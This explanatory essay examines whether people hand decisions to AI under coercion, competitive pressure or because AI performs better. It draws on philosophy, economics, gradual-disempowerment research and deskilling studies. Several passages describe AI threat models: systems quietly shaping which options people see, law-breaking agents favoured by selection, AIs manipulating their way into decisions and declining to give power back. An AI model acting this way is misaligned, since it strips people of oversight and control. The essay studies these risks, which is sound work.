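# Coerced and voluntary delegation of decisions to AI systems

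## What it means to hand a decision to AI, freely or under pressure

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence means letting an AI system make or carry out the decision without a person's approval. Shops let software set prices, banks let it turn down loan applications, and programmers let it change code on their machines. In each case, some control passes from a person to a system. People may hand it over because an employer or an adversary threatens them, because rivals who delegate would otherwise outdo them, or because they think the system decides better than they do. So when people lose control because AI decides more, they may have been pushed into it or have chosen it.

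Why people hand a decision to AI affects which remedy would help them. A law against threats would help workers whose employer threatens them. It would do little for a firm that is only trying to keep up with competitors, and nothing for a patient who hands a decision to a machine because the machine is good at it.

### From advice to action

A shop manager may ask an AI system how many umbrellas to order and then decide for herself, which is advice. She may let the system draft each order for her to approve. Or the system may place the orders itself, and she looks at the bill at the end of the month. Only the last arrangement is delegation in the strict sense, because no person approves the orders before they go out. Many arrangements fall in between. The system might order alone below a certain sum, or send each order after an hour unless she objects, so that her silence counts as approval.

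When the manager must approve each action, it can be unclear who is deciding. If she gets two hundred draft orders a day and spends five seconds on each, it is hard to say that she decides what the shop buys. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observed that shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

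Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must pick one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. With probability *E* the superior learns what each project is worth, and with probability *e* the subordinate does. Both have to spend effort to learn. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite project, which earns her *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which earns her *αB* on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how far their interests agree. She accepts, because the alternatives are to do nothing or to pick blindly and risk a disaster. Her expected payoff, after subtracting the cost *g* of her own effort, is

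$$U = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. Suppose the superior manages to study one case in ten and the subordinate nine in ten. The subordinate's proposal then settles 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of all cases, although the superior could overrule it in every one.

The superior need not be lazy or foolish to rubber-stamp a proposal, since it is her best move given what she knows. Aghion and Tirole say that conditions such as overload and urgency make rubber-stamping more common, and they describe an overloaded superior as someone who "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". Late involvement also matters. Outside members of a thesis jury who first get involved when the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. An AI system that drafts orders faster than anyone can read them puts the shop manager in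 much the same position. She keeps the formal authority, but the approval button is evidence of little more than that.

### How far control has moved

The concern about where this delegation leads is called gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) used the term for a loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture that happens as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any AI seizing power. Elections and company boards might well survive this loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority could persist after effective influence had gone, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence.

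Researchers differ on whether people would be pushed into handing decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at all levels to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and expect those who resist to lose out eventually to those who do not. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2023) stresses instead that ceding decision-making power to AI is not inevitable and would result from collective human decisions. These claims are closer than they sound, because people may find it very hard to refuse alone what they could refuse together. Chan and colleagues also note that the risk might not be large enough to worry any single party.

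Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, tried to quantify the process in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They started from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who is in them.

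A small committee shows what these metrics pick up. Five people vote by majority, so any three of them form a minimal coalition, and there are ten such trios. AI can then reduce human agency along any of the model's three pathways:

- Human disenfranchisement means fewer people in deciding roles. If two members leave and their seats lapse, any two of the remaining three can settle a matter, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three.
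- AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain deciding power. If two AI systems join the original five people, a majority takes four votes. There are now 35 minimal coalitions, and only five of them consist entirely of people.
- AI agenda control means that AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. All five people keep their votes, but an AI system draws up the shortlist.

If the system draws up the shortlist, a count of votes would show no change. But an option the system leaves off cannot win even if all five members would have wanted it. The system therefore belongs to every decisive coalition for that option, and a proper count has to include it. Boudreaux regards this pathway as the most subtle. In an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he said that people would not know about the options the AI had excluded. He also said that he lays out his own ideas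 before consulting a model, even when he is only seeking advice and not delegating a decision, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human junta would also meet this definition, which depends only on the number of coalitions, so one also has to watch who belongs to them. Boudreaux gave several reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state once AI systems were in control. The systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

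The model measures how far control has moved, but not why. Two hospitals could both let an AI system decide which patients get a bed, one because the system did better than the doctors in a long trial, the other because an insurer threatened to stop paying. Their coalitions could be identical in number, size and membership. The simpler warning signs that Boudreaux mentions, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, also leave the reason unclear. Overrides may be rare because the system is seldom wrong, because staff expect trouble if they disagree with it, or because they have no time to check. Distinguishing these cases requires some account of what it means to force somebody.

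### Threats, offers and acceptable alternatives

In everyday speech "coercion" can cover almost any kind of social pressure. Philosophers mostly use it more narrowly, and much of their discussion goes back to an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. Applied to an employer who wants staff to stop writing reports by hand and leave them to an AI system, the employer coerces an employee if and only if:

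- the employer aims to keep her from choosing to write reports by hand;
- the employer communicates a claim to her;
- the claim indicates that if she does write by hand, the employer will bring about some consequence, such as a fine, that makes this less desirable to her than not doing it;
- she finds the claim credible;
- she does not write by hand;
- part of her reason is to make the fine less likely.

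On Nozick's account, a threat coerces someone only if they comply because of it. Two colleagues might get the same memo threatening a fine for writing by hand. One switches to AI because of the fine, while the other had already decided to switch and barely reads the memo. The employer has coerced only the first. A mandate with a penalty therefore proves that somebody made a threat, but it does not show how much of the delegation that followed was due to it.

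A bonus for using AI can change behaviour as effectively as a fine, but most theorists say that only the fine could coerce. On the usual view, a threat would leave a person worse off than some baseline, and an offer would not. Whether a proposal counts as a threat therefore depends on which baseline is chosen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can expect, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him, and the second verdict seems right. Similarly, suppose a company has paid a Christmas bonus for twenty years and now pays it only to staff who use the AI system. The company is threatening staff if the baseline is what they had come to expect, but a manager who thinks of the bonus as a gift will call it an offer.

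Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the starting point for later work, applies a moral test to such cases. Under this test, a proposal coerces if it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The test handles the slave case well, but it is harder to apply to AI at work, because one would first have to establish whether an employee has any right to go on doing the job by hand. Dismissing a worker who shirks looks like ordinary commerce, but the two sides will disagree about whether refusing an AI tool is shirking. It is more practical to use coercion in a narrow and morally neutral sense, to mean getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off. An outsider can usually find out whether that happened. Some justified threats will count as coercion in this sense, so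 the label alone does not imply that anyone did wrong.

Often, though, a person's options are poor even when nobody has threatened them. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when other people's actions limit someone's options, the person's choice is still voluntary if those people acted within their rights. A worker who must either take a bad job or starve takes the job voluntarily if nobody violated his rights. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper who hands her clients' accounts to an AI system because every other bookkeeper in town has done so acts voluntarily, since her competitors were entitled to buy the software.

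Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argued that Nozick's account of voluntary choice contains fatal mistakes, and that libertarian defences of the unrestrained market rest on a definition of this kind. Her own account, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, makes no reference to rights. It holds that choices are voluntary if they "are not made because there is no acceptable alternative", and it judges whether an alternative is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being. On this account, the bookkeeper's choice is voluntary if she would only earn somewhat less by refusing, but not if she delegates because she would otherwise lose her livelihood, even if her competitors have done nothing wrong. A bookkeeper with no acceptable alternative still chooses voluntarily if she would have bought the system anyway because she dislikes reconciling bank statements.

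Olsaretti's definition seems better for delegation to AI. People are arguing partly about whether firms should be free to replace human judgement, and a definition that assumes the answer cannot help them. Zwolinski (2026) similarly complains in *Are Markets Coercive?* that libertarian accounts of coercion will persuade only those who already accept the moral premise.

But in the same reply, Olsaretti complicates her definition by allowing that the moral character of the options can affect whether a choice is voluntary. Suppose a doctor is convinced that an AI system misses fewer tumours than she does. She would lose nothing personally by keeping the decision, but she may think that doing so would be indefensible towards her patients. If that makes the alternative unacceptable, a system could make delegation non-voluntary simply by being good enough. It is probably more sensible to say that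 her choice was voluntary and that she had an excellent reason for it.

### Whether competition can coerce

Marx described situations like the bookkeeper's in *Capital Volume One*, where he wrote of the "coercive laws of competition." In his example, an article sells for twelve pence. One manufacturer, looking for a gain, adopts a method that doubles his output, so that each article embodies only nine pence of value. He sells at ten, which undercuts everyone else and still leaves him an extra penny on each piece. His competitors lose sales until they adopt the method too, which they do to avoid further losses. Once they all have, the extra penny disappears.

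Friedrich Hayek would not have called this coercion. In *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*, Hayek (1981) argued that a coercer must be able to foresee what the other person will do and must want to bring it about, and that his action must put that person in a position that the person regards as worse than if he had done nothing. A competitor who buys an AI system may well leave the bookkeeper worse off, but he does not intend to make her buy one as well, and would prefer that she never did.

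Hayek made an exception for someone who controls all the water in an oasis and uses that position to exact unusual services from people who depend on it. He considered this coercion, even though the owner appears only to be setting terms for a sale. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an online marketplace that reaches nearly all the customers in some trade and lists only sellers who let its software set their prices. Those sellers can identify someone who wants them to delegate and can hurt them if they refuse.

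This disagreement is partly about whether to start from the coerced person's situation or from the coercer, a contrast Anderson draws in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. Marx considered the manufacturer who has to adopt or go out of business and concluded that he is forced, while Hayek looked for a person applying the force and found none in an ordinary market. Other positions fall between these two. Franklin-Hall (2025), in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, discusses Waheed Hussain's objection that markets draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgement. This would fit an industry in which every firm delegates to AI although no one ever concluded that doing so was a good idea. Zwolinski grants that markets coerce in a purely descriptive sense, but thinks this is seldom worrying where there is real competition and a decent safety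 net, and often worrying in a company town.

Someone who makes a threat can withdraw it, or a court can stop them. When people are at a disadvantage if they don't delegate because their rivals do, nobody has made a threat, and no single rival can remove the disadvantage by choosing not to delegate. "Competitive pressure" is a better name for this than "coercion", though the choice of word doesn't matter much. Whether someone under competitive pressure still delegates voluntarily depends, as with the bookkeeper, on how bad the alternative is.

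### Whose choice it was

The directors of a bank compare an AI system with their loan officers, prefer the system and adopt it without outside pressure. For a loan officer, that decision is an order to let the system's verdict stand. Herbert Simon, whose definition of authority Aghion and Tirole quote, held that a worker accepts a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance", and an officer who took the job in order to judge applicants may find this order well outside hers. So "the bank delegated voluntarily" is true of the directors but possibly false of the officer, and it leaves out the applicants, who have the most at stake and were not consulted. The reverse also happens when directors adopt a system because they fear their competitors, while the staff are delighted to be rid of the work.

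A bank that freely delegates decisions to AI may still take on priorities it never chose, because the vendor has a say in them too. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) points out that the vendor of a commercial AI system fixes its values in training. After that, the customer can adjust only prompts and workflows, and the individual user only the questions. To test how much room this leaves, Park gave twenty scenarios, each with two courses of action, to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training and one from after. In alignment training, a vendor tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Llama was substantially less able to reverse its recommendation after this training, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so, but the evidence for them is indirect,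 since Park had no versions from before alignment training to compare them with. Alignment training also changed whose interests came first when the models ranked stakeholders.

### Neither pushed nor persuaded by results

Some delegation is neither coerced nor voluntary. A head teacher may buy a marking system because she wrongly believes it is more accurate than her staff, though no one threatened her and she had acceptable alternatives. A firm may hand over its pricing because it wrongly thinks all its rivals have. If it also wrongly thinks it would otherwise go under, the pressure is imaginary but affects its conduct just as real pressure would. Better information would help both the head teacher and the firm, but it would not help someone who is being threatened. Olsaretti accepted the philosopher Ben Colburn's point that a person's beliefs can affect whether a choice is voluntary, and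 then asked whether only some kinds of belief should count.

Delegation can also happen by default, as when an update to an office program turns on a feature that answers routine messages and the user never turns it off. She has delegated something, since replies now go out that she did not approve. But the vendor chose this, and it would be odd to say that she chose it or that anyone forced her.

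Some people delegate to shift blame. An official who has to refuse benefit claims may prefer that a system refuse them, so he can tell claimants the computer decided. He may want the system even if it is no better than he is and no one else is using one. It can suit him to keep signing the letters, which preserves his formal authority while the system holds the real authority. But this may not protect him. Park notes that managers who rely on commercial AI remain responsible for the decisions.

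## Two arguments for how people could lose control, and four tests to tell them apart

Writers who warn of gradual disempowerment mostly set aside blame-shifting and default settings, and give two other reasons why people would hand over so much to AI. One is that people who keep decisions for themselves will lose to rivals who delegate. The other is that people will delegate simply because AI will make better decisions. Many writers use both, although the two reasons lead to different predictions about what people would do if they could agree on a common rule.

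### The argument from competition

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which several technology companies turn a new planning algorithm into software that advises managers. The advice is profitable, and managers find that the software can also manage their staff directly and even settle some disputes. Companies that automate fewer of their decisions fall behind and come under pressure to automate more. The most automated companies close deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

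Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, on generous retirement terms. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and because the products are cheap and plentiful, it is hard to show in court that the companies harm anyone. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. In the end, the companies use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines do not.

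Critch then varies the details and reaches the same ending. In one variant, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules loosen them because business is moving to countries with lax ones. He concludes that competitive pressure could drive the process no matter who takes each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant: if one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up.

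But the first managers in the story adopt the software because it makes them money, and only their competitors are forced to follow. So this argument also depends on the system being good enough, in some respect, for somebody to want it without being pressured.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a similar process in evolutionary terms. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents would probably meet all three conditions, since companies will use different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy those that do well. Hendrycks expects supervisors to check the agents' work carefully at first. After months or years with nothing to correct, he expects companies to drop the checks to save time. They would then replace detailed instructions with open-ended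 goals, and give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. He expects companies and countries that resist to lose out to those that don't.

He also expects competition to select among the agents. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will tend to do better and companies will tend to copy it. If he is right, competition affects which agents people delegate to as well as how much they delegate.

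This argument depends on how severe the competition is, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. A firm with a patent or very loyal customers can also survive for a long time while letting people make decisions, even if that is more expensive. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), a list compiled by the research group AI Impacts, treats competition as a separate argument and includes the objection that nobody knows in which direction AI will shift the world's many competitive situations.

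Kulveit and colleagues apply the competitive argument to governments as well as firms. They expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and perhaps to become uncompetitive. Governments that rely on people for defence or economic planning could fall behind other governments. Pressure to use AI can also arise without a market. If much of a society's conversation and entertainment passes through AI systems, someone who avoids them loses touch with other people.

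### The argument from superior performance

People might hand over most decisions even if nobody had a rival. In *three impacts of machine intelligence*, Paul Christiano (2014) asked readers to imagine 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. With a thousand workers per person, a manager could give each worker about 29 seconds in an eight-hour day, and with ten thousand, about three seconds. The machines would also increasingly surpass people at planning and deciding. Christiano considered human management increasingly implausible in such a world.

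Christiano used PepsiCo as an example. The company currently has to serve human interests because it consists of people, who are legally bound to act for other people. A PepsiCo that ran itself might pursue profit for its own sake, and could be useful to society while doing so. He considered this forecast more speculative than his other two, that growth would accelerate and that wages would fall.

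Katja Grace and two co-authors later broke the argument into premises in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024). They start from the car, which people may soon find it a disadvantage to drive themselves, and suggest that the pattern could spread to every use of human judgement:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
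2. Where competence matters, most decisions will therefore probably go to AI systems.
3. AI systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they can manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

Only the second premise is about delegation. The third is about AI systems taking decisions, which could happen even if people delegated very little. The second premise is also less obvious than it looks, because people may care about things other than competence. Some would accept a worse result to decide for themselves, and the amount they give up is their control premium. If the premium is large and widespread, better AI alone would not make people hand over most decisions.

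Grace and her co-authors count low cost and speed as forms of superiority, along with quality of thought, which brings their argument close to the competitive one. A firm with no competitors may have little interest in a cheap system that decides no better than a person, but in a crowded market the first firm to buy it can undercut the others.

### Whether owners stay in control

The main objection on the AI Impacts page is that people do not generally seem to lose power by using software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. A driver who lets a navigation system choose every turn still chooses where to go. If AI works like this, the fourth premise is false, because AI systems could make nearly all decisions while their owners remained in charge.

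One reply is that owners who stay closely involved will fall behind. Christiano expected the AIs that people leave alone to outnumber and outperform those under close human management. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same reply to the economist Tyler Cowen in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He argues that many owners will deliberately make their AIs autonomous because this is more efficient, and will outcompete those who refuse. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

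This reply defends the argument from superior performance by adding competition to it, but another reply works without competition. AI Impacts quotes an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, and he can't use interviews or trial periods to tell which applicants have his interests at heart and which only appear to. He would own the company, but whoever he appointed would have the real authority.

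The objection therefore seems right about software whose results its owner can check, as the driver can check whether she has arrived. The objection is weaker for a system that runs a company for ten years, because the owner may be unable to tell whether another strategy would have served her better.

### Where the arguments mix

Some of the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe do not come from competition with rivals. People may turn to AI because it offers more patience and affection than they can easily get from others. A government may want AI administrators that work around the clock, apply policy consistently, cost less in the long run, take no bribes and build no power base of their own. Later in the paper, Kulveit and colleagues combine the two arguments. As AI proves effective, they write, companies will face more pressure to adopt it, states will see a greater strategic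 need for it, and individuals will find more personal benefit in it.

Mowshowitz describes the same handover in both ways. He writes that people will "voluntarily" grant AIs more and more power, and also that every company, person and government will be "forced" to put AI in charge. These could both be true, because each of them could be free to refuse, in the sense that nobody threatens them, and still be in a situation they would all like to escape.

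### Two games with the same adoption figures

Suppose two haulage firms of equal size can each let an AI system take over some of their decisions. In the bidding game, the system bids for contracts. If only one firm uses it, that firm wins work from its rival, but if both use it, they drive prices down. In the routing game, the system plans the lorries' routes and saves fuel without affecting the other firm. The table shows what one firm earns in each case.

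| This firm | Its rival | Bidding game | Routing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps human decisions | Keeps human decisions | 10 | 10 |
| Delegates | Keeps human decisions | 12 | 14 |
| Keeps human decisions | Delegates | 5 | 10 |
| Delegates | Delegates | 7 | 14 |

In the bidding game, a firm earns more by delegating, whether or not its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps humans in charge of decisions, and 7 instead of 5 if the rival delegates. So both delegate and earn 7, though each would have earned 10 if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the routing game, both firms also delegate, but they are better off for it.

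Let $d$ be 1 if the firm delegates and 0 if it does not, and let $r$ be the same for its rival. The firm's earnings are then

$$\text{bidding: } 10 + 2d - 5r \qquad\qquad \text{routing: } 10 + 4d.$$

In the bidding game, a firm that delegates gains 2 and makes its rival lose 5. The firm ignores that loss because it falls on someone else. The routing game has no such loss.

Every firm delegates in both games, so adoption figures alone cannot show whether firms are trapped or satisfied. Their votes on a ban covering both firms would differ, however. They would vote for the ban in the bidding game, where it would raise their earnings from 7 to 10, but against it in the routing game, where it would cost them 4 each. The AI Layoff Trap, an economic model of firms that replace workers with AI, describes a trap similar to the one in the bidding game.

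Real cases can mix the two. Suppose one system both plans routes and bids, so that delegating to it earns a firm 6 and costs its rival 4. When both firms delegate, each earns 12, compared with 10 when neither does, so on earnings alone neither wants a ban. But the director of one firm dislikes leaving decisions to software and would give up as much as 4 to make them herself. A ban would therefore be worth 14 to her, compared with 12 now, and she would vote for it. She delegates anyway, because if she alone held out, her firm would earn 6, and even with the 4 she places on deciding, that would be worth only 10 to her. The other director has no such preference and would vote against the ban, so only the first is trapped, even though both firms use the same system and earn the same profits.

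### Four tests

Investigators seldom know the payoffs in a real case, so they have to look for signs of them. Four tests follow from the games, and each can mislead.

The rivals test is whether people want to delegate more when their rivals delegate, while their beliefs about the AI's quality stay the same. Beliefs must stay the same because a firm that sees its rival buy a system may simply conclude that the system is good. Experiments can vary what others do and hold the rest fixed, and researchers have done this with parents deciding whether to buy AI for their children.

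The rivals test would miss the trap in the bidding game. Delegating is worth 2 to a firm whether or not its rival delegates, so the rival's choice should not change how much the firm wants to delegate. If a firm that held out alone earned 3 instead of 5, delegating would be worth 2 before the rival delegated and 4 afterwards, and the test would detect the pressure. This second pattern may be more common in practice, since a firm close to bankruptcy has more reason to act, but a negative result still does not rule out a trap. A positive result can also occur without one. If hauliers' systems could share loads with one another, each firm would have more reason to buy a system as others did, just as telephones became more useful as more people had them. All the firms might be glad of the change.

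The common-ban test, which is more direct, is to ask those who delegate whether they would prefer a rule that stopped everyone from delegating, themselves included. This separates the two games cleanly, but the answers depend on what people think the rule would be like. A trapped firm may reject a ban because it expects foreign competitors to ignore the rule. A firm with a poor AI system may support a ban to hold back a rival with a better one. The test also leaves out people who are affected by the delegation but don't delegate themselves. If two firms' pricing systems learned to keep prices high, both firms would oppose a ban, but the customers paying those prices would not be asked.

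Delegation under threat needs a different test. The lifted-pressure test measures how much delegation remains after a mandate, penalty or rivalry is removed or eased. Suppose a dispatcher gets results worth 10 to her when she plans routes by hand and 8 when she leaves them to the system. If her employer fines her 3 for working by hand, she delegates, because 8 is more than 7, even though no rival is involved. If the employer drops the fine, she goes back to planning by hand.

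If people keep using a system after the mandate ends, that doesn't show their use was voluntary from the start. The dispatcher may have come to like the system while she had to use it. She may also have forgotten how to plan routes, or her employer may have thrown away the maps. The opposite error is also possible, because people may drop a useful system if they resent having had to use it.

To pass the performance test, the AI must have done better than the person or group it replaced, by the delegator's own goals, and the delegator must have had evidence of this before handing over. If the AI did worse, or nobody checked, superior performance cannot explain the decision to delegate, though a mistaken belief in it still might. A good result is harder to interpret. In the bidding game, the first firm to delegate earns 12 instead of 10. A trial at that firm would show a real improvement, but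 the improvement would disappear once its rival had the same system. Judging whether the industry gained requires comparing the 7 earned when both firms delegate with the 10 earned when neither does. Better performance also doesn't rule out coercion, because an employer can threaten staff into using a system that really is better than they are.

The tests are therefore most useful together. If the AI did better in a trial beforehand, users kept delegating after the mandate ended, and they would oppose a common ban, they probably delegated because they wanted to. With only one of these findings, it would be hard to tell why they delegated.

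### How free delegation can turn into dependence

Even a firm that delegated freely may later find that it cannot reverse the decision. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes how this could happen. People stay competent through practice, and a capable AI system takes over that practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may gradually lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out, which she needs to review them well. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss can start before any AI system arrives, because people have less reason to train for work they expect AI to do. The resulting shortage of skill then makes the AI more necessary.

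In the routing game, human decisions are worth 10 and delegated ones 14. Suppose that after five years the firm's planners have left or are out of practice, and human decisions are worth only 6. If the vendor now raises its fee by 6, delegation is worth 8. The firm is worse off than before it bought the system, but it will keep paying because returning to human decisions would leave it with only 6. Nobody threatened the firm, and it faced no pressure from a rival. On Olsaretti's definition, its original choice was voluntary, but its present one may not be if earning 6 is unacceptable.

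Medicine provides some of the best evidence on whether skills fade. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor still decides, so this is advice rather than delegation in the strict sense. Across 20 randomised trials, such software raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

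*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software at the end of 2021. After the introduction, the centres switched the software on or off according to the date. The comparison left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

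A fall of six points in three months is large for such experienced doctors, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not assign doctors to the two periods at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, the season and a different mix of patients as other possible explanations. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also hardly changed. The doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become less attentive when working without it, rather than less able.

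A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards, but almost all of the gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. So the doctors apparently neither lost skill nor learned much.

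The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is consistent with a modest loss, but hardly with one as large as the Polish estimate. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their individual results are weak evidence. Skill loss from AI in colonoscopy is possible but unproven. The doctors in both studies were still examining patients themselves. Someone who has delegated a task completely gets no practice and might lose skill faster.

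### Why the cause matters for remedies

In the bidding game, a binding rule against delegation would earn each firm an extra 3, so both have reason to support it and even to help pay for enforcement. The rule needs enforcement because a firm gains 2 by cheating while its rival obeys. A voluntary pledge or an appeal to one firm's conscience would probably fail for the same reason. Similarly, Critch argues that it can be easier to persuade his whole group of walkers to skip the restaurant than to persuade one member. He proposes easing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, to complement building AI systems with strong preferences against pushing people aside.

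The same rule in the routing game would leave each firm 4 worse off. Neither would gain from the other's obedience, so neither would have a reason to report a violation. Such a rule could still be justified if delegation harmed outsiders or if many small handovers together threatened human control. But a government would have to impose it on firms that wanted to evade it. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits to be harder to impose the more value they sacrifice. They also warn that if only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and thinks restricting the use of AI would take far more coordination than restricting its development.

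When people delegate willingly, preserving the option of human decision-making may be more promising than forbidding the use of AI. The World Economic Forum article recommends that people who use AI in their jobs regularly practise without it, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Neither measure requires anyone to believe that people decide better than AI, but both cost money. A firm under heavy competitive pressure would be tempted to skip the practice sessions unless its rivals had to hold them too.

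Delay can also change who would support a rule. Suppose both firms in the bidding game lose their skilled staff, so that each would earn only 6 if both returned to human decisions, compared with the 7 each now earns by delegating. A ban that both would have welcomed at the start would now leave them worse off, and an investigator who applied the common-ban test at this point would conclude that they had never been trapped.

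## Parents who buy AI for their children because others do

Some of the clearest evidence that people adopt AI because others do comes from experiments with parents of teenagers. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reported four experiments, and the journal version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), added four more. The two main experiments had 1,992 participants with children aged 13 to 18. One took place in the United States, and the other also included parents in Canada and the United Kingdom. Parents stated how much an AI subscription for their child was worth to them if few or many other teenagers used AI, which is a form of the rivals test. They also said whether they would prefer that no student used it, which is a form of the common-ban test.

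### How the researchers got honest prices

People asked to name a price in a survey lose nothing by answering carelessly, so the researchers used a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. They offered parents three months of a premium plan for Claude, worth $60, for their child to use on schoolwork. Each parent named the most money she would give up for it, and the researchers then drew the amount of a cash bonus at random. She got the subscription if her figure was higher than the bonus, and the cash otherwise.

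Suppose the subscription is worth $25 to a parent. If she names $40 and the bonus is $30, she gets the subscription when she could have had $30. If she names $10 and the bonus is $15, she gets $15 instead of the subscription. She avoids both mistakes by naming $25. She can't bargain for a larger bonus, because her figure doesn't affect its size. Only one parent in 100 received a prize. The method is also hard to understand. Only 49.9 per cent of parents passed a question about how it worked, and the researchers excluded the rest.

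Each parent gave four figures, one each for scenarios in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in her state used AI. The researchers told parents that the scenario closest to the true share would count. They later found that more than 70 per cent of teenagers used AI at least rarely in every region they observed except South Dakota, so money almost always depended on the 80 per cent answer. A parent who guessed this had little reason to think hard about the other three answers. On average, though, parents considered all four scenarios fairly likely.

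### What parents would pay

In the American experiment, which had 993 participants, the average price parents offered rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use by other teenagers. Over the whole range, it rose from about $17 to about $28, or by more than 60 per cent. A parent who sees four scenarios in a row may feel that she ought to give rising figures, so the researchers later showed another 186 parents only one scenario each. Parents offered $17.98 on average when 20 per cent of other teenagers used AI and $26.02 when 80 per cent did, a smaller but still large rise of 45 per cent.

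The researchers also tested whether a warning about harm would reduce demand. All parents in the American experiment read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students are using it. About half, chosen at random, also read that secondary-school students with access to GPT scored nearly 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning when later tested without it. The warning was based on a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students in Turkey, in which scores were 17 per cent lower.

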